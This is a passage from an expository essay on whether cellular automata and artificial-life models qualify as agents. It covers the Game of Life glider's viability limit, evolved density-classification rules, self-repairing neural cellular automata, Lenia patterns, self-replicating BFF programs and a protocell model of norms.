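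1. They listed the glider's processes and the links between them. The boundary cells were a difficulty, since some of their neighbours lie outside the glider. For these cells they used "partial" processes, which leave the outside neighbours open and so cover every way of filling them in. The result was a network of 352 processes (one for each of the 22 cells in each of the 16 configurations) and 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 contribute nothing further to the network, because they concern cells that the glider sheds as it moves.
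2. They recovered the glider's shape from the network alone. Each process fixes how nine cells lie relative to one another, so an algorithm can fit the processes together like a jigsaw puzzle. They formed sixteen groups, which matched the sixteen configurations.
3. They merged all the links leading from one configuration to another into a single arrow for each class of surroundings. This gave an interaction graph, a map of every change that a glider can undergo and still be a glider. It was identical to the graph that Beer had found by trying every case.
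4. They used the graph to sort all possible local situations into those without a glider, those with a glider that will last another tick, and those with a glider about to perish.

The last step must also include a further ring of 32 cells, which do not touch the glider, because living cells beyond the glider's boundary can still break it up. At tick 0, the boundary reaches down to row 4. If there are three living cells in row 6, at (6,1), (6,2) and (6,3), all 24 cells bordering the glider are still dead, as on an empty grid. At the next tick, (5,2) comes alive because it touches all three. But the glider has moved down, and (5,2) should now be one of its dead boundary cells. A tick later, (4,3) has four living neighbours instead of three and stays dead, so the pattern breaks up.

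The glider, the cells bordering it and the outer ring make 22 + 24 + 32 = 78 cells, which can be alive or dead in 2^78 ways. Beer and colleagues counted them as follows:

| Local configuration | Number |
|---|---|
| No glider in the middle | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |
| A glider that survives the next tick | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| A glider that perishes at the next tick | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |

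About one configuration in 2.1 million has a glider in the middle. The glider survives the next tick in 183,360,743,800,832 of these 144,059,980,566,233,088 configurations, or 0.127 per cent. This is lower than the average of Beer's two earlier figures because the outer ring, which was empty in those calculations, can now contain anything.

### Why gliders survive more often than this

The figure of 0.127 per cent gives equal weight to every arrangement of the surrounding cells, so it does not measure how often gliders survive in a grid that has been running for some time, where most cells are dead. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), Beer ran many randomly filled grids of 100 by 100 cells. When between 15 and 60 per cent of the cells were alive at the start, the proportion eventually fell to about 2.9 per cent. If living cells were scattered independently at that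 density, all 56 cells around a glider would be dead about one time in five, and the glider would then be safe for the next tick.

Beer found that almost all the gliders in a random starting grid perish at once, and that nearly all those present a tick later are new. The expected number of starting gliders per cell is 16*p*^5(1 − *p*)^17, where *p* is the chance that a cell starts alive, because a glider has sixteen configurations and each needs five living and seventeen dead cells. This number is highest at a density of 5/22, which gives about 1.2 gliders on a grid of 100 by 100. Over a wide range of starting densities, the number of gliders peaks at around tick 60 and then declines very slowly towards zero. A glider's likely lifespan therefore depends on the history of its grid, but its viability limit is the same on every grid.

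### Whether a glider stays within its limit by its own doing

A system can have an intrinsic limit without doing anything to stay within it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of the philosophers behind the three conditions for agency, calls a system adaptive if it can detect whether its state is heading towards its viability limit or away from it, and acts to avoid reaching it. Beer and colleagues describe this as a picture of agents that sense their limits and change in response, and they object that a glider cannot do this. Its next state depends on its own cells and the 24 bordering them, but its survival also depends on the outer ring. With three living cells in row 6, it does exactly what it would do on an empty grid.

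This means the glider cannot sense the limit itself, but regulation does not require that. Beer and colleagues point to earlier models in which an agent stays alive by responding to something that usually accompanies danger, although this method may be more fragile. *E. coli* does much the same when it follows a chemical that usually indicates food. So the glider's inability to sense the outer ring does not show that it cannot regulate itself.

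Gaul argues, more radically, that an adaptive system is on a surviving course from the start and never steers away from its intrinsic limit. That limit already takes into account everything the system can do, so a glider at its limit will perish whatever it does. If some response could have saved the glider, its situation would have counted as one that it survives. On this view, we see regulation only when we mentally set one part of the system aside as the regulator and ask what would happen to the rest.

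The first part of this is correct, but it applies to any system whose behaviour follows from its state and its surroundings. A bacterium that reaches food was also on a surviving course from the start, partly because it swims. We can find out what the swimming contributes by comparing it with a bacterium whose flagella do not turn. If the second one starves where the first survives, the swimming makes a difference that does not depend on how we describe them. No such experiment is possible with a glider, because it has no part that we could disable while leaving the rest intact. If we change any one of its twenty-two cells, it is no longer a glider.

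### The three conditions

Of the criteria for autonomy, the glider does best on individuality. Its processes depend on one another in a closed network, and the pattern breaks up without them. It is harder to say how far this individuality is independent of observers.

The glider does much worse on interactional asymmetry, the condition that an agent be an active source of its interactions. The same rule governs the cells on both sides of its boundary, and influence travels in both directions at one cell per tick. The most promising candidate for an action is its movement, which brings it into contact with new cells, but it moves in the same way whatever lies ahead and turns only if its surroundings turn it. Gaul suggests that an interaction is asymmetric to the extent that the system's way of interacting depends on its internal state, as when *E. coli* switches between swimming straight and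 tumbling, and accepts that self-production alone does not guarantee this. A glider meets this condition slightly, because a wedge and a rocket respond differently to the same surroundings. It would be safer remaining a wedge, which can survive about three times as many immediate surroundings as a rocket, but it changes shape every tick unless its surroundings happen to prevent it.

Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, tried to measure how far a pattern's surroundings determine what it becomes. Their simplest case is a single cell, whose current state affects its next state only when exactly two of its neighbours are alive, as in 28 of the 256 possible neighbourhoods.

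For larger patterns, they take all the surroundings that lead from one state to a particular next state, and count those in which a pattern in some other state would have become something else. If there are none, the surroundings alone determine the outcome. They express the result as an entropy, which is zero if the surroundings always determine the outcome and one bit if two outcomes are equally common. When a glider changes from one shape to the other, the entropy is only 0.011 or 0.065 bits, depending on which shape it starts in. The lower value comes from 32 exceptions in 32,800 cases.

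These numbers fit the verdict that a glider hardly directs its own course, but they are not a very good test of it. The 32 exceptions come from a different pattern, which Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands call the worm, so they concern what another pattern would have done in the glider's place. The measure also captures only how open an outcome is, and a random outcome is open too. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands write cautiously of a "latent" agency that more complex systems might exploit, and they deny that any pattern in the Game of Life is an agent in the cognitive sense. They also doubt that a minimal system could regulate its surroundings, since they think this would take something like representation or experience. That seems too demanding, because a bacterium changes its surroundings by swimming elsewhere, and it is far from obvious that it needs representation or experience to do so.

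The glider does not meet the criterion of normativity, although this is where its viability limit should help most. The limit separates situations that preserve the glider from those that destroy it, whether or not anyone is watching. But a norm in the sense defended earlier also requires the system to compensate for departures from it, which a glider never does. A glider also can't do badly while it still exists, whereas Barandiaran's imaginary cell can make too little membrane for some time before it bursts. Gaul thinks that "good" and "bad" only summarise what a system does, so that a shortage of nutrients is bad for *E. coli* because *E. coli* avoids it. By that test nothing is bad for a glider, because it doesn't avoid anything.

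Dennett's claim that gliders truly avoid eaters has the same problem. A collision would destroy the glider whether or not anyone observed it. But a glider that passes an eater without touching it follows the same path it would have followed if the eater had not been there.

The glider is therefore not an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Unlike a thermostat, it has an intrinsic viability limit, but it lacks the adaptive regulation that would make staying within that limit a norm of its own.

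### Who decides where a glider ends

Even the limit depends partly on people's choices. Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organisation. They acknowledge that the limit would be different if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as surviving. The same question arises for a block, a square of four living cells that never changes when left alone. Gaul shows a block that gains two living cells from a disturbance and is an ordinary block again a tick later. Under the strict rule, the first block has ended and a second has replaced it, though most people would probably say that one block had recovered.

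A glider's identity over time also needs a rule. Beer counts a glider as the same one from one tick to the next if the later pattern lies entirely within the area that the earlier one could have influenced. Someone watching a glider on an empty grid would see only four configurations, all in one direction. Gaul explains that an observer needs further considerations, such as symmetry, to treat all sixteen configurations as states of the same individual. Without them, a glider that changed direction would count as a new individual.

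These choices matter, but they do not make the limit extrinsic. A householder can set a thermostat's dial at will, but once someone has defined a glider, the rule determines which surroundings it will survive. Two people who use the same definition will therefore get the same 0.127 per cent. Biologists may also disagree about exactly when a bacterium dies without doubting that it can die.

### A pattern that needs no food

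The other main objection is that nothing in the Game of Life uses energy or wears out. A bacterium must keep taking in food, and Jonas traced its norms to this need, but a glider survives best when the cells around it are empty.

Beer and colleagues offer a partial reply: a system can have an intrinsic limit only if it is precarious, meaning that it emerges from some underlying material into which it can decay. The glider is precarious because it can break up into cells that go on following the rule without it. A controller in a simulation is not precarious if its programmer has simply declared it dead, because it has not broken up into anything.

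The reply shows that a glider can be destroyed, but not that it has to act to secure what it needs to survive. It must keep producing new living cells, and the pattern is lost if one fails to appear, but it needs nothing from outside except to be left undisturbed. Beer concedes that self-producing systems in a more realistic physics would depend on a flow of energy and material, and has tried out a version of the Game of Life in which an outside force holds certain cells alive or dead. In one example, a pattern that would otherwise collapse lasts as long as the force keeps a single cell alive, but the pattern does nothing to secure that support.

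### Larger neighbourhoods and continuous space

The glider's failings might be due only to its small size. Gaul repeated the analysis in Larger than Life, a family of cellular automata with the same type of rule but larger neighbourhoods. In one of these, each cell responds to a neighbourhood of 121 cells, including itself. A dead cell comes alive if 34 to 45 of them are alive, and a living cell survives if 34 to 58 are. This rule has its own versions of the block and the glider, built from many more cells. Gaul then turned to RealLife, the limit of Larger than Life as the neighbourhoods grow indefinitely. Its space is continuous, but time still advances in steps. In 2024 Beer and colleagues had written that it was not yet clear how to apply their procedure in continuous space.

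The method worked in both settings except on some oscillating patterns, and Gaul could again derive interaction graphs and viability limits. The problem with sensing the limit remained. Every pattern that moves or changes shape depends on cells beyond those that can affect it at the next tick, however large the neighbourhood is.

Size alone therefore does not make a glider able to look after itself. Gaul identifies two features of these automata that real chemistry lacks. Their components cannot move, and each process immediately uses up what the last one made, so nothing can drift to where it is needed or be stored until it is needed. A bacterium relies on moving molecules around and keeping some in reserve. Gaul proposes next studying lattice models of fluids, in which particles travel from cell to cell.

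## Cellular automata evolved or trained for a task

For some cellular automata, researchers choose what the cells should achieve and use a search program to find a rule that achieves it. No one writes out the resulting behaviour, but people set the standard for judging it, whereas a glider's movement isn't judged against any standard. Some of these automata also repair damage to their patterns, which a glider never does, so they are a better test of whether a system can adopt a standard as its own.

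### Finding the majority

In the density classification task, each cell in a ring starts as a one or a zero, and all cells must end in whichever state most of them started in. This is trivial for a program that can count the whole ring. But each cell has access to the states of only a few neighbours, and with only two states of its own it cannot store a count.

The cells can fail at the task if each one copies the majority among itself and the cell on either side. The left-hand column below shows this rule on a ring of seven cells, where the last cell is next to the first and four cells start as ones.

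```
         majority rule     two rules in turn
tick 0   1 1 1 0 0 1 0     1 1 1 0 0 1 0
tick 1   1 1 1 0 0 0 1     1 1 0 1 0 0 1   traffic rule
tick 2   1 1 1 0 0 0 1     1 0 1 0 1 0 1   traffic rule
tick 3                     0 1 0 1 0 1 1   traffic rule
tick 4                     1 0 1 0 1 1 1   majority rule
tick 5                     1 1 0 1 1 1 1   majority rule
tick 6                     1 1 1 1 1 1 1   majority rule
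```

At the first tick, the sixth cell becomes a zero because both its neighbours are zeros, and the seventh becomes a one because both its neighbours are ones. After that, every cell agrees with at least one neighbour, so nothing changes again and the ring never reaches an answer.

The right-hand column follows Henryk Fukś's method from *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*. Under the traffic rule, each 1 moves one cell to the right if that cell is a 0. This spreads out the 1s without changing their number. By tick 3, no two 0s are adjacent, but two 1s are. Under the majority rule, this pair grows by one cell at each end per tick until it fills the ring. The method always gives the right answer, but, as Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das point out in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, it needs a central controller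 to count the ticks and change the rule halfway through.

### Breeding a rule

Crutchfield and colleagues wanted to know whether a genetic algorithm could find a single rule for the task. They used rings of 149 cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side. Those seven cells have 128 possible combinations of states, and a rule gives the next state for each, so there are 2^128 possible rules.

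Each run began with 100 random rules. The program tested every rule on 100 random rings, and the rule's fitness was the fraction it classified correctly within 298 ticks. A ring counted as correct only if every cell ended in the right state. The program kept the 20 best rules, filled the other 80 places by splicing pairs of them and occasionally flipping an entry, and repeated the process for 100 generations.

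Over 300 runs, the best rules used one of three strategies. Crutchfield and colleagues tested examples of each on 10,000 new rings. They set every cell at random, so most majorities were narrow and the test was harder than the breeding had been. The accuracies below are for one example of each strategy.

| Strategy | Runs | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
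| Expand any long block of one state | 280 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Compare regions by moving signals | 9 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

A typical block-expanding rule turns every cell into a one unless the ring contains about eight zeros in a row, in which case the zeros spread over the whole ring. The rule scored about 90 per cent on the easier rings that the program used for breeding. But a long ring is likely to contain such a block by chance, so on rings of 999 cells the rule does little better than guessing.

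The rules with moving signals can compare regions much wider than any cell's neighbourhood. Within a few ticks, the ring settles into regions of ones and regions of zeros. A boundary with ones on its left and zeros on its right stays still. If the zeros are on the left, a checkerboard opens up between the two regions, and its edges move apart at one cell per tick.

Suppose the ring has one region of 64 zeros and one of 85 ones. The edge of the checkerboard moving through the zeros reaches the fixed boundary after 64 ticks, when the other edge still has 21 ones to cross. The collision produces a new boundary that moves at three cells per tick and leaves ones behind it. About 64 ticks later, it catches up with the other edge of the checkerboard, and the whole ring is ones. If the region of zeros had been larger, the mirror image of this process would have filled the ring with zeros.

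Nobody designed these signals, and the fitness function did not reward them, because it depended only on the final state of the ring. Crutchfield and colleagues have good evidence that the signals perform the computation. They built a model that kept only the signals' speeds, collisions and starting frequencies, and it predicted an accuracy of 77.5 per cent for their best rule, matching the measured accuracy. Other researchers later evolved a rule that reached 86 per cent on 149 cells.

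### Why every rule makes mistakes

Land and Belew also tried to evolve better rules. According to *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014), their difficulties made them wonder whether a perfect rule existed, and they proved that no single two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood can classify rings of every length correctly.

*Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives a shorter proof, whose main step is to show that a perfect rule could never change the number of ones. Suppose a rule with three neighbours on each side turned some ring of five cells with three ones into a ring with four ones. Seven copies of the original five cells, placed end to end and followed by eight zeros, form a larger ring with 21 ones and 22 zeros, so the right answer is all zeros.

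At the next tick, each copy gains a one. Only the three cells at each end of the row of copies can behave differently, because their neighbourhoods include some of the added zeros. So at least 28 − 6 = 22 of the 43 cells are ones, and the majority has changed. A perfect rule would now have to turn every cell into a one, which is the wrong answer for the ring it started with. Similar constructions rule out every other gain or loss. But a rule that never changes the number of ones can't turn a mixed ring into all ones or all zeros, so there is no perfect rule.

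Bušić and colleagues prove the same for rules that involve chance, although *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) reports that such rules can make the error rate arbitrarily small. The result also depends on how the cells are connected. *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem* (2026) describes networks other than regular grids in which copying the local majority works.

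### Syntactic autonomy

The computer scientist Luis Rocha sees the evolved signals as a first step towards a kind of autonomy that living things have. *Syntactic Autonomy* (Rocha, 2000) distinguishes two senses of agency. An agent in the weak sense reacts to its present state and surroundings, while one in the strong sense also has a stable memory that it can consult at any time, as a cell can read a gene that has stayed the same for many generations. The gene's meaning depends on a code, and the cell contains the machinery for reading that code. Rocha calls having such a code syntactic autonomy, and argues that without it we cannot really speak of autonomy.

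The signals in the evolved rings have something like a grammar, with six kinds of signal and fixed rules for what each collision produces. In an earlier paper, also titled *Syntactic Autonomy*, Rocha (1998) called the signals "an autonomous sign system". The later paper omits "autonomous" from this description. Both papers acknowledge that the signals are not full symbols, because symbols should not depend so closely on one task. The rings also have no separate memory, so by Rocha's definition they are agents only in the weak sense.

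To make the signals less specific, Rocha evolved rules for two tasks at once, majority and AND. In the AND task, each half of the ring, leaving out the middle cell, counts as "on" if most of its cells start as ones. The ring must end as all ones if both halves are on, and as all zeros otherwise. One rule classified 78 per cent of 149-cell rings correctly in the majority task and 77 per cent in the AND task.

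A shared code seems to matter for performance. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) studied the majority task with two groups of cells that communicate differently. On rings of 50 cells, with 30 per cent of them in the smaller group, the cells took longer to agree as the difference in communication grew, and their accuracy fell when the difference was large.

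### When a ring gives the wrong answer

Even if the signals form a code, that doesn't settle whether a ring that misclassifies has failed by any standard except the experimenter's. Rocha's two tasks can be used to test this. Suppose that 50 of the 74 cells in one half start as ones, and 30 of the 74 in the other. Ones are in the majority overall, so the majority task requires all ones. But only one half is on (mostly ones), so the AND task requires all zeros.

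Nothing in the ring indicates which task it is performing, so only the experimenter's choice of task makes the result right or wrong. If the ring ends as all ones, the same sequence of cell states counts as a success at one task and a failure at the other. This is the case for roughly a quarter of random rings.

Crutchfield and colleagues describe another mistake. A ring started with 48 per cent ones, but after eight ticks its regions of ones covered 65 cells and its regions of zeros only 44. The signals then compared these regions correctly, and every cell became a one. In *Cellular Automata with a Purpose*, a working note on an earlier version of the experiments, Creak (1994) suggested that the evolved rules might be "a reliable way to solve some other, unidentified, problem". In this case the problem is roughly to compare the sizes of the regions that form in the first few ticks.

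Someone who thinks that functions come from a history of selection could object that the signals are there because they helped earlier rules classify rings correctly, so a ring that misclassifies is malfunctioning whether or not anybody is watching. The history of the checkerboard fits this view well. It first appeared in generation 8, when removing it made no difference. In a descendant from generation 17, removing it cut accuracy from 59.5 to 54 per cent, so by then it had acquired a function.

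But the rule acquired this function under what Crutchfield and colleagues call an "externally imposed fitness function". If they had bred rules only for the AND task, a rule that gave the majority answer would have counted as malfunctioning wherever the two tasks disagree. Selection explains how the researchers' standard shaped the rule, but does not make that standard the rule's own.

A wrong answer also has no effect on the ring, since all ones is equally stable whether it is right or wrong. The genetic algorithm checked the answers during breeding and discarded the worst rules. This is consistent with Rocha's view that the meaning of such signals depends on the environment that selects them. Syntactic autonomy therefore concerns whether a system has its own code, and the system can use that code to meet a standard set by someone else.

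### Growing a picture and repairing it

In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained an automaton to grow a chosen picture from a single cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one indicates how far it belongs to the pattern, and twelve have no preset meaning. A neural network with about 8,000 adjustable parameters computes each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. All the cells use the same network, but on average only a random half of them update at each step.

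The training objective was to match a picture 40 pixels across, such as a lizard. The program let the pattern grow for 64 to 96 ticks, measured the squared difference from the picture at every pixel, and adjusted the network to reduce it. The trained patterns grew, but after tick 96 some died out, some kept growing without limit, and some were almost stable.

To make the patterns last, Mordvintsev and colleagues kept a pool of 1,024 patterns and started new training rounds from the results of earlier ones. The network then had to preserve the lizard as well as grow it. When they removed half of a finished pattern or cut a square out of its middle, some patterns regrew part of what they had lost. The lizard regrew particularly well, although its training had never included damage.

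They then added damage to the training by erasing a circle from each of the three patterns closest to the picture in every group of eight. The new networks repaired much more, including rectangular holes, which were not in their training. Mordvintsev and colleagues show these recoveries in animations but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the repair fails.

Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) describes later work on where this robustness comes from. Ben Hartl, Sebastian Risi and Michael Levin gave an automaton a memory that could store the picture. When it only had to reproduce the picture, it did so from memory. When they added noise to the training, it relied on the network instead and could then learn a new picture much faster. Other researchers have trained neural cellular automata to multiply matrices and solve visual puzzles.

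### Whether repair is self-maintenance

When a cellular automaton trained to grow a picture of a lizard regrows the lizard's tail, the pattern seems to be looking after itself. After training, it repairs damage without being told to and without anything comparing it with the target picture. Whether this makes it autonomous depends on whether the pattern needs what it restores in order to exist. People chose the picture, but that doesn't rule out autonomy, because an agent can make an inherited norm its own.

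The experiments show that a pattern can match the target picture without being able to maintain itself. In the first experiment, a pattern could match the lizard at tick 96, fully meeting the training objective, and die out soon afterwards. Departing from the picture may also make a pattern more durable. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that when the automaton was trained to withstand damage to the eyes, it sometimes grew a third eye as a spare.

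On the organisational view, regrowing a tail is self-maintenance only if the tail helps to keep the rest of the pattern going. One could test this by holding the tail's cells empty and watching the body. If the body lasted just as well, the regrowth would be more like a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl, which the marble doesn't need to do to keep existing. If the body decayed, the tail would belong to a self-maintaining organisation, and regrowing it would be adaptive regulation even though someone else had chosen its shape.

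The cells depend on one another to some extent, because the program empties any cell that has no well-established cell in the three-by-three block around it. But the programmers set the threshold for this, so it is an extrinsic limit for a single cell. Mordvintsev and colleagues do not report an experiment testing whether the parts of a finished lizard need one another. Their results are good evidence that training can produce robust behaviour that nobody wrote by hand. A low error does not show whose standard that behaviour meets, because the program calculates the error in the same way whether or not the pattern depends on the result.

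In living things, repair and survival are more closely linked. The AI researcher Ken Stanley cautioned in Quanta Magazine that evolution never had an ideal fish to copy. A fish's shape had to work well enough for fish to live and breed, whereas the lizard's shape only had to match a picture.

### Patterns that get past obstacles

Survival matters more in experiments with Lenia, a family of cellular automata that generalise the Game of Life to continuous values. Earlier researchers had found many moving patterns in Lenia by hand, but collisions often destroyed them. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, automated the search for sturdier patterns. They placed hand-made obstacles in one layer of the grid and let the search program change the rule and the starting pattern in another.

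The search program repeatedly chose a target position on the grid. It then adjusted the rule and the starting pattern to bring the pattern's centre of mass as close as possible to the target by the end of the run, despite obstacles in various places. The targets became more difficult as the search progressed. The method's name, "intrinsically motivated goal exploration", may be misleading, because the search program generates the targets, the pattern has no access to them, and people chose its final position as the measure of success.

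The search found patterns that kept moving and held together when they met obstacles. They could detect an obstacle only when it deformed them, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch. The patterns also withstood changes of scale, random updating and collisions with one another, which were not part of the training. When several shared a grid, some attracted one another or reproduced, although each had been trained alone. Hamon and colleagues conclude that the patterns have primitive forms of sensorimotor agency.

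That conclusion is more plausible here than for the evolved rings. A pattern that stays whole but stops ten cells short of its target has failed only by the training objective. Nothing on the grid marks the target, so the pattern cannot correct its course towards it. But a pattern that breaks up against an obstacle ceases to exist, regardless of the training objective. If it changes shape or direction on contact in a way that keeps it whole, this looks like adaptive regulation, and staying whole is a good candidate for the pattern's own norm.

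The comparison with patterns found by hand is not quite enough to establish this, because the two kinds of pattern follow different rules and may differ in many other ways. A better test would suppress a single pattern's response to obstacles, leave everything else intact, and check whether the pattern then breaks up. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) also tests how such patterns respond to disturbance, by subjecting four moving Lenia patterns to "informational occlusions", which withhold information from them. It explains their behaviour by treating Lenia as a dynamical system, and examines where they fall on a spectrum of agency.

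In Sakana AI's recent *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, several neural automata share a grid and keep learning throughout the simulation, rather than only before it starts. Each adjusts itself to grow, but the designers still chose growth as the objective. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a version of Lenia that conserves total matter, lets patterns evolve without a fixed fitness function.

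## Simulated agents whose survival depends on what they do

Flow-Lenia removes the fitness function, the most obvious way for a designer to impose a standard on simulated agents. What happens to the agents then depends on the laws of their world and on what they do in it. Other simulations go further and let an agent die if it behaves badly. Both approaches bring a simulated agent closer to a bacterium's situation, but an agent's survival can depend on its behaviour without the agent registering how it is doing.

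### Programs that copy themselves

The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a world of short programs in a shared memory, in the early 1990s. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Ray started it with a colony of programs that included a self-copying one he had written by hand. The programs competed for processor time and memory while random mutations altered them. They diversified, and some became parasites on other programs. A later system, Avida, works in much the same way but gives programs extra running time for performing additional calculations. Its designers choose which calculations earn this reward, so they again impose a standard.

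Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, wanted to know whether self-copying programs could arise without a hand-written ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In their language, BFF, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing. The instructions move two heads along the string, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and start or end a loop.

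In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each joined string as a single program, then split it back in two. Instructions and data shared the same string, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. No program received a score, and the number of programs never changed.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could detect a takeover from the size of the soup after compression, since many copies of one string compress much better than random strings. One of the successful programs is essentially a loop that copies a byte, moves both heads one place and repeats. It writes its copy backwards, but the copy still works because the program reads the same in both directions.

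Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested whether luck at the start could explain these results. They ran 1,000 new random soups for 128 rounds each and found a takeover in 3 of them. When they put one hand-written replicator into each soup, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs. Replicators were therefore rarely present at the start. Takeovers were also about as frequent without random mutations as with them, and the researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

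Some of the same researchers have since qualified that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a way to detect individual replicators before they spread. Their test runs a program next to random partners and checks whether most of its bytes survive five successive rounds of copying. To find a replicator, they had to test 5 million programs on average in an interacting soup, compared with 29 million when they drew programs entirely at random. When they drew about half the bytes from the ten or so instructions, they had to test only 450,000.

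Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but a replicator cannot spread without it. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build on pieces already combined by copying, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

### Why copying is not self-evaluation

Nobody wrote or scored these replicators. Those that copy themselves well become common and the others disappear, but this is not a standard of the replicators' own, because a replicator does not detect whether it is becoming common. About half the time, a lone replicator is the second program in its pair, so its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. The replicator does nothing to avoid this, and it copies itself in the same way even when few copies are left.

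A replicator also does not need to copy itself to exist. A program that does nothing stays in the soup until a mutation or another program changes it. Copying preserves a kind of program rather than the individual that does the copying. The salmon that dies after spawning raised a similar problem, but a salmon also has to keep itself alive until it reaches the spawning ground.

A replicator that counted the copies around it and copied faster when there were few would come closer to evaluating itself, because it would be responding to something about how its lineage was doing. One would still have to show that the lineage or the program had a norm of its own, and that the count measured how well that norm was met.

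### Designing a world and designing a standard

Taylor (2002), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems by Evolved Constraints*, argues that artificial-life researchers build too much into their worlds. Tierra lets programs interact with their surroundings in only a few predefined ways, such as requesting memory or reading a neighbour's instructions. In other work, including early simulations of autopoiesis, researchers design both the individuals and the laws of their world to produce a particular behaviour. Taylor thinks we can learn little from either approach about how life began in a world that, presumably, nobody designed for it.

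The random soups avoid some of this criticism because they contain no hand-made individuals. But *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that they rely on a fixed interpreter, the program that determines what each instruction does. Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the language. In a variant of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by chance. They then devised a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none arose after billions of executions.

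This is good evidence that designers strongly influence whether replicators appear, but it does not show that designers impose the replicators' norms. A bacterium did not choose the laws of chemistry that determine what will destroy it, but those laws are not a standard that someone else has set for it. Similarly, individuals in a simulated world could have norms of their own even if a programmer chose that world's laws.

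A fitness function is different because the designer decides what counts as a good result. Taylor used one in experiments that evolved "genes" to force certain cells of a cellular automaton into chosen states, scoring each set of genes by how closely the grid came to match a target picture. The best of 500 runs scored 84.8 out of 100. Taylor concluded that it might be more productive to let many individuals share a grid with no target, where each would survive or die according to the automaton's rule and what its neighbours did. The designer would still supply the rule but would no longer judge the results.

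### A protocell with a calculable norm

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, set out to show how a system's own dynamics could determine what is good or bad for it. Their model is a protocell, a very simple imaginary cell, reduced to two chemicals. F is food, and A stands for all the substances that make up the cell's metabolism:

```
2A + F  ⇌  3A
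A       →  waste

d[A]/dt = −k_b[A]³/6 + k_f[F][A]²/2 − k_d[A]
```

Square brackets denote concentrations. In the forward reaction, two units of A turn a unit of food into a third A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily decays. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose (k_b = 0.45, k_f = 1 and k_d = 1), the equation becomes:

```
d[A]/dt = −0.075[A]³ + 0.5[F][A]² − [A]
```

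To find out when the cell can sustain itself, one looks for concentrations at which [A] stops changing. It stops at [A] = 0, when the cell is dead. Dividing the equation by [A] gives the other cases:

```
[F] = 0.15[A] + 2/[A]
```

The right-hand side has a minimum of about 1.095, at an [A] of about 3.65. If the food level stays below that minimum, the cell dies however much A it has. At a food level of 1.4, the equation has two solutions for [A], 1.76 and 7.57. If a cell starts with [A] above 1.76, its [A] moves to 7.57 and stays there, but if it starts below 1.76, its [A] keeps falling.

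Barandiaran and Egbert use this to divide the cell's possible states into regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if the food supply stays as it is. In the precarious region, it will die unless the supply changes. They add a terminal region, in which the cell is still alive but will die whatever happens.

A cell with [A] = 3 and [F] = 1 is in a precarious state, because its [A] is falling at a rate of 0.525 and the food level is too low for any cell to survive. The table shows what would happen if the food level suddenly changed and then stayed at its new value.

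| New food level | Rate of change of [A] | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.425 | The cell runs down faster |
| 1.0 (no change) | −0.525 | The cell runs down |
| 1.1 | −0.075 | The cell runs down more slowly at first, but still dies |
| 1.2 | +0.375 | The cell recovers, and [A] settles at about 5.63 |

More food is good for this cell and less is bad, and anyone who does the calculation will get the same answer. A rise in the food level to 1.1 is in the right direction but too small. Delay increases the amount of food needed, and once [A] has fallen to 1.5, the food level has to exceed 1.56. A fall in [A] is not always bad, though. At a food level of 1.4, a cell with [A] = 9 also loses A, but it settles safely at 7.57.

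In practice, food is likely to increase gradually. For every precarious state, the normative field gives the smallest steady rise in food that would return the cell to the viable region before it dies. For the cell with [A] = 3 and [F] = 1, solving the equation numerically shows that a rise of 0.1 per unit of time is enough, but 0.05 is not. Cells with less A need a larger rise because they have less time, so the size of the required rise measures how badly a living cell is doing.

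### Whether the protocell's limit is stipulated

Beer and colleagues, who derived the glider's viability limit, list this model among those with extrinsic limits. The equation does not support this for the border between viable and precarious states, because the food level at that border, 1.095, was not written into the model but follows from the rates at which A forms and breaks down. If A decayed 20 per cent faster, the cell would need a food level of at least 1.2.

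The equation does not by itself produce the border of the terminal region, because it implies that a large enough supply of food could rescue a cell with any A left. To get a point of no return, Barandiaran and Egbert have to add a limit on how fast the food level can change. They suggest this limit could come from the permeability of the cell's membrane, which is biologically reasonable, but the equation does not include a membrane.

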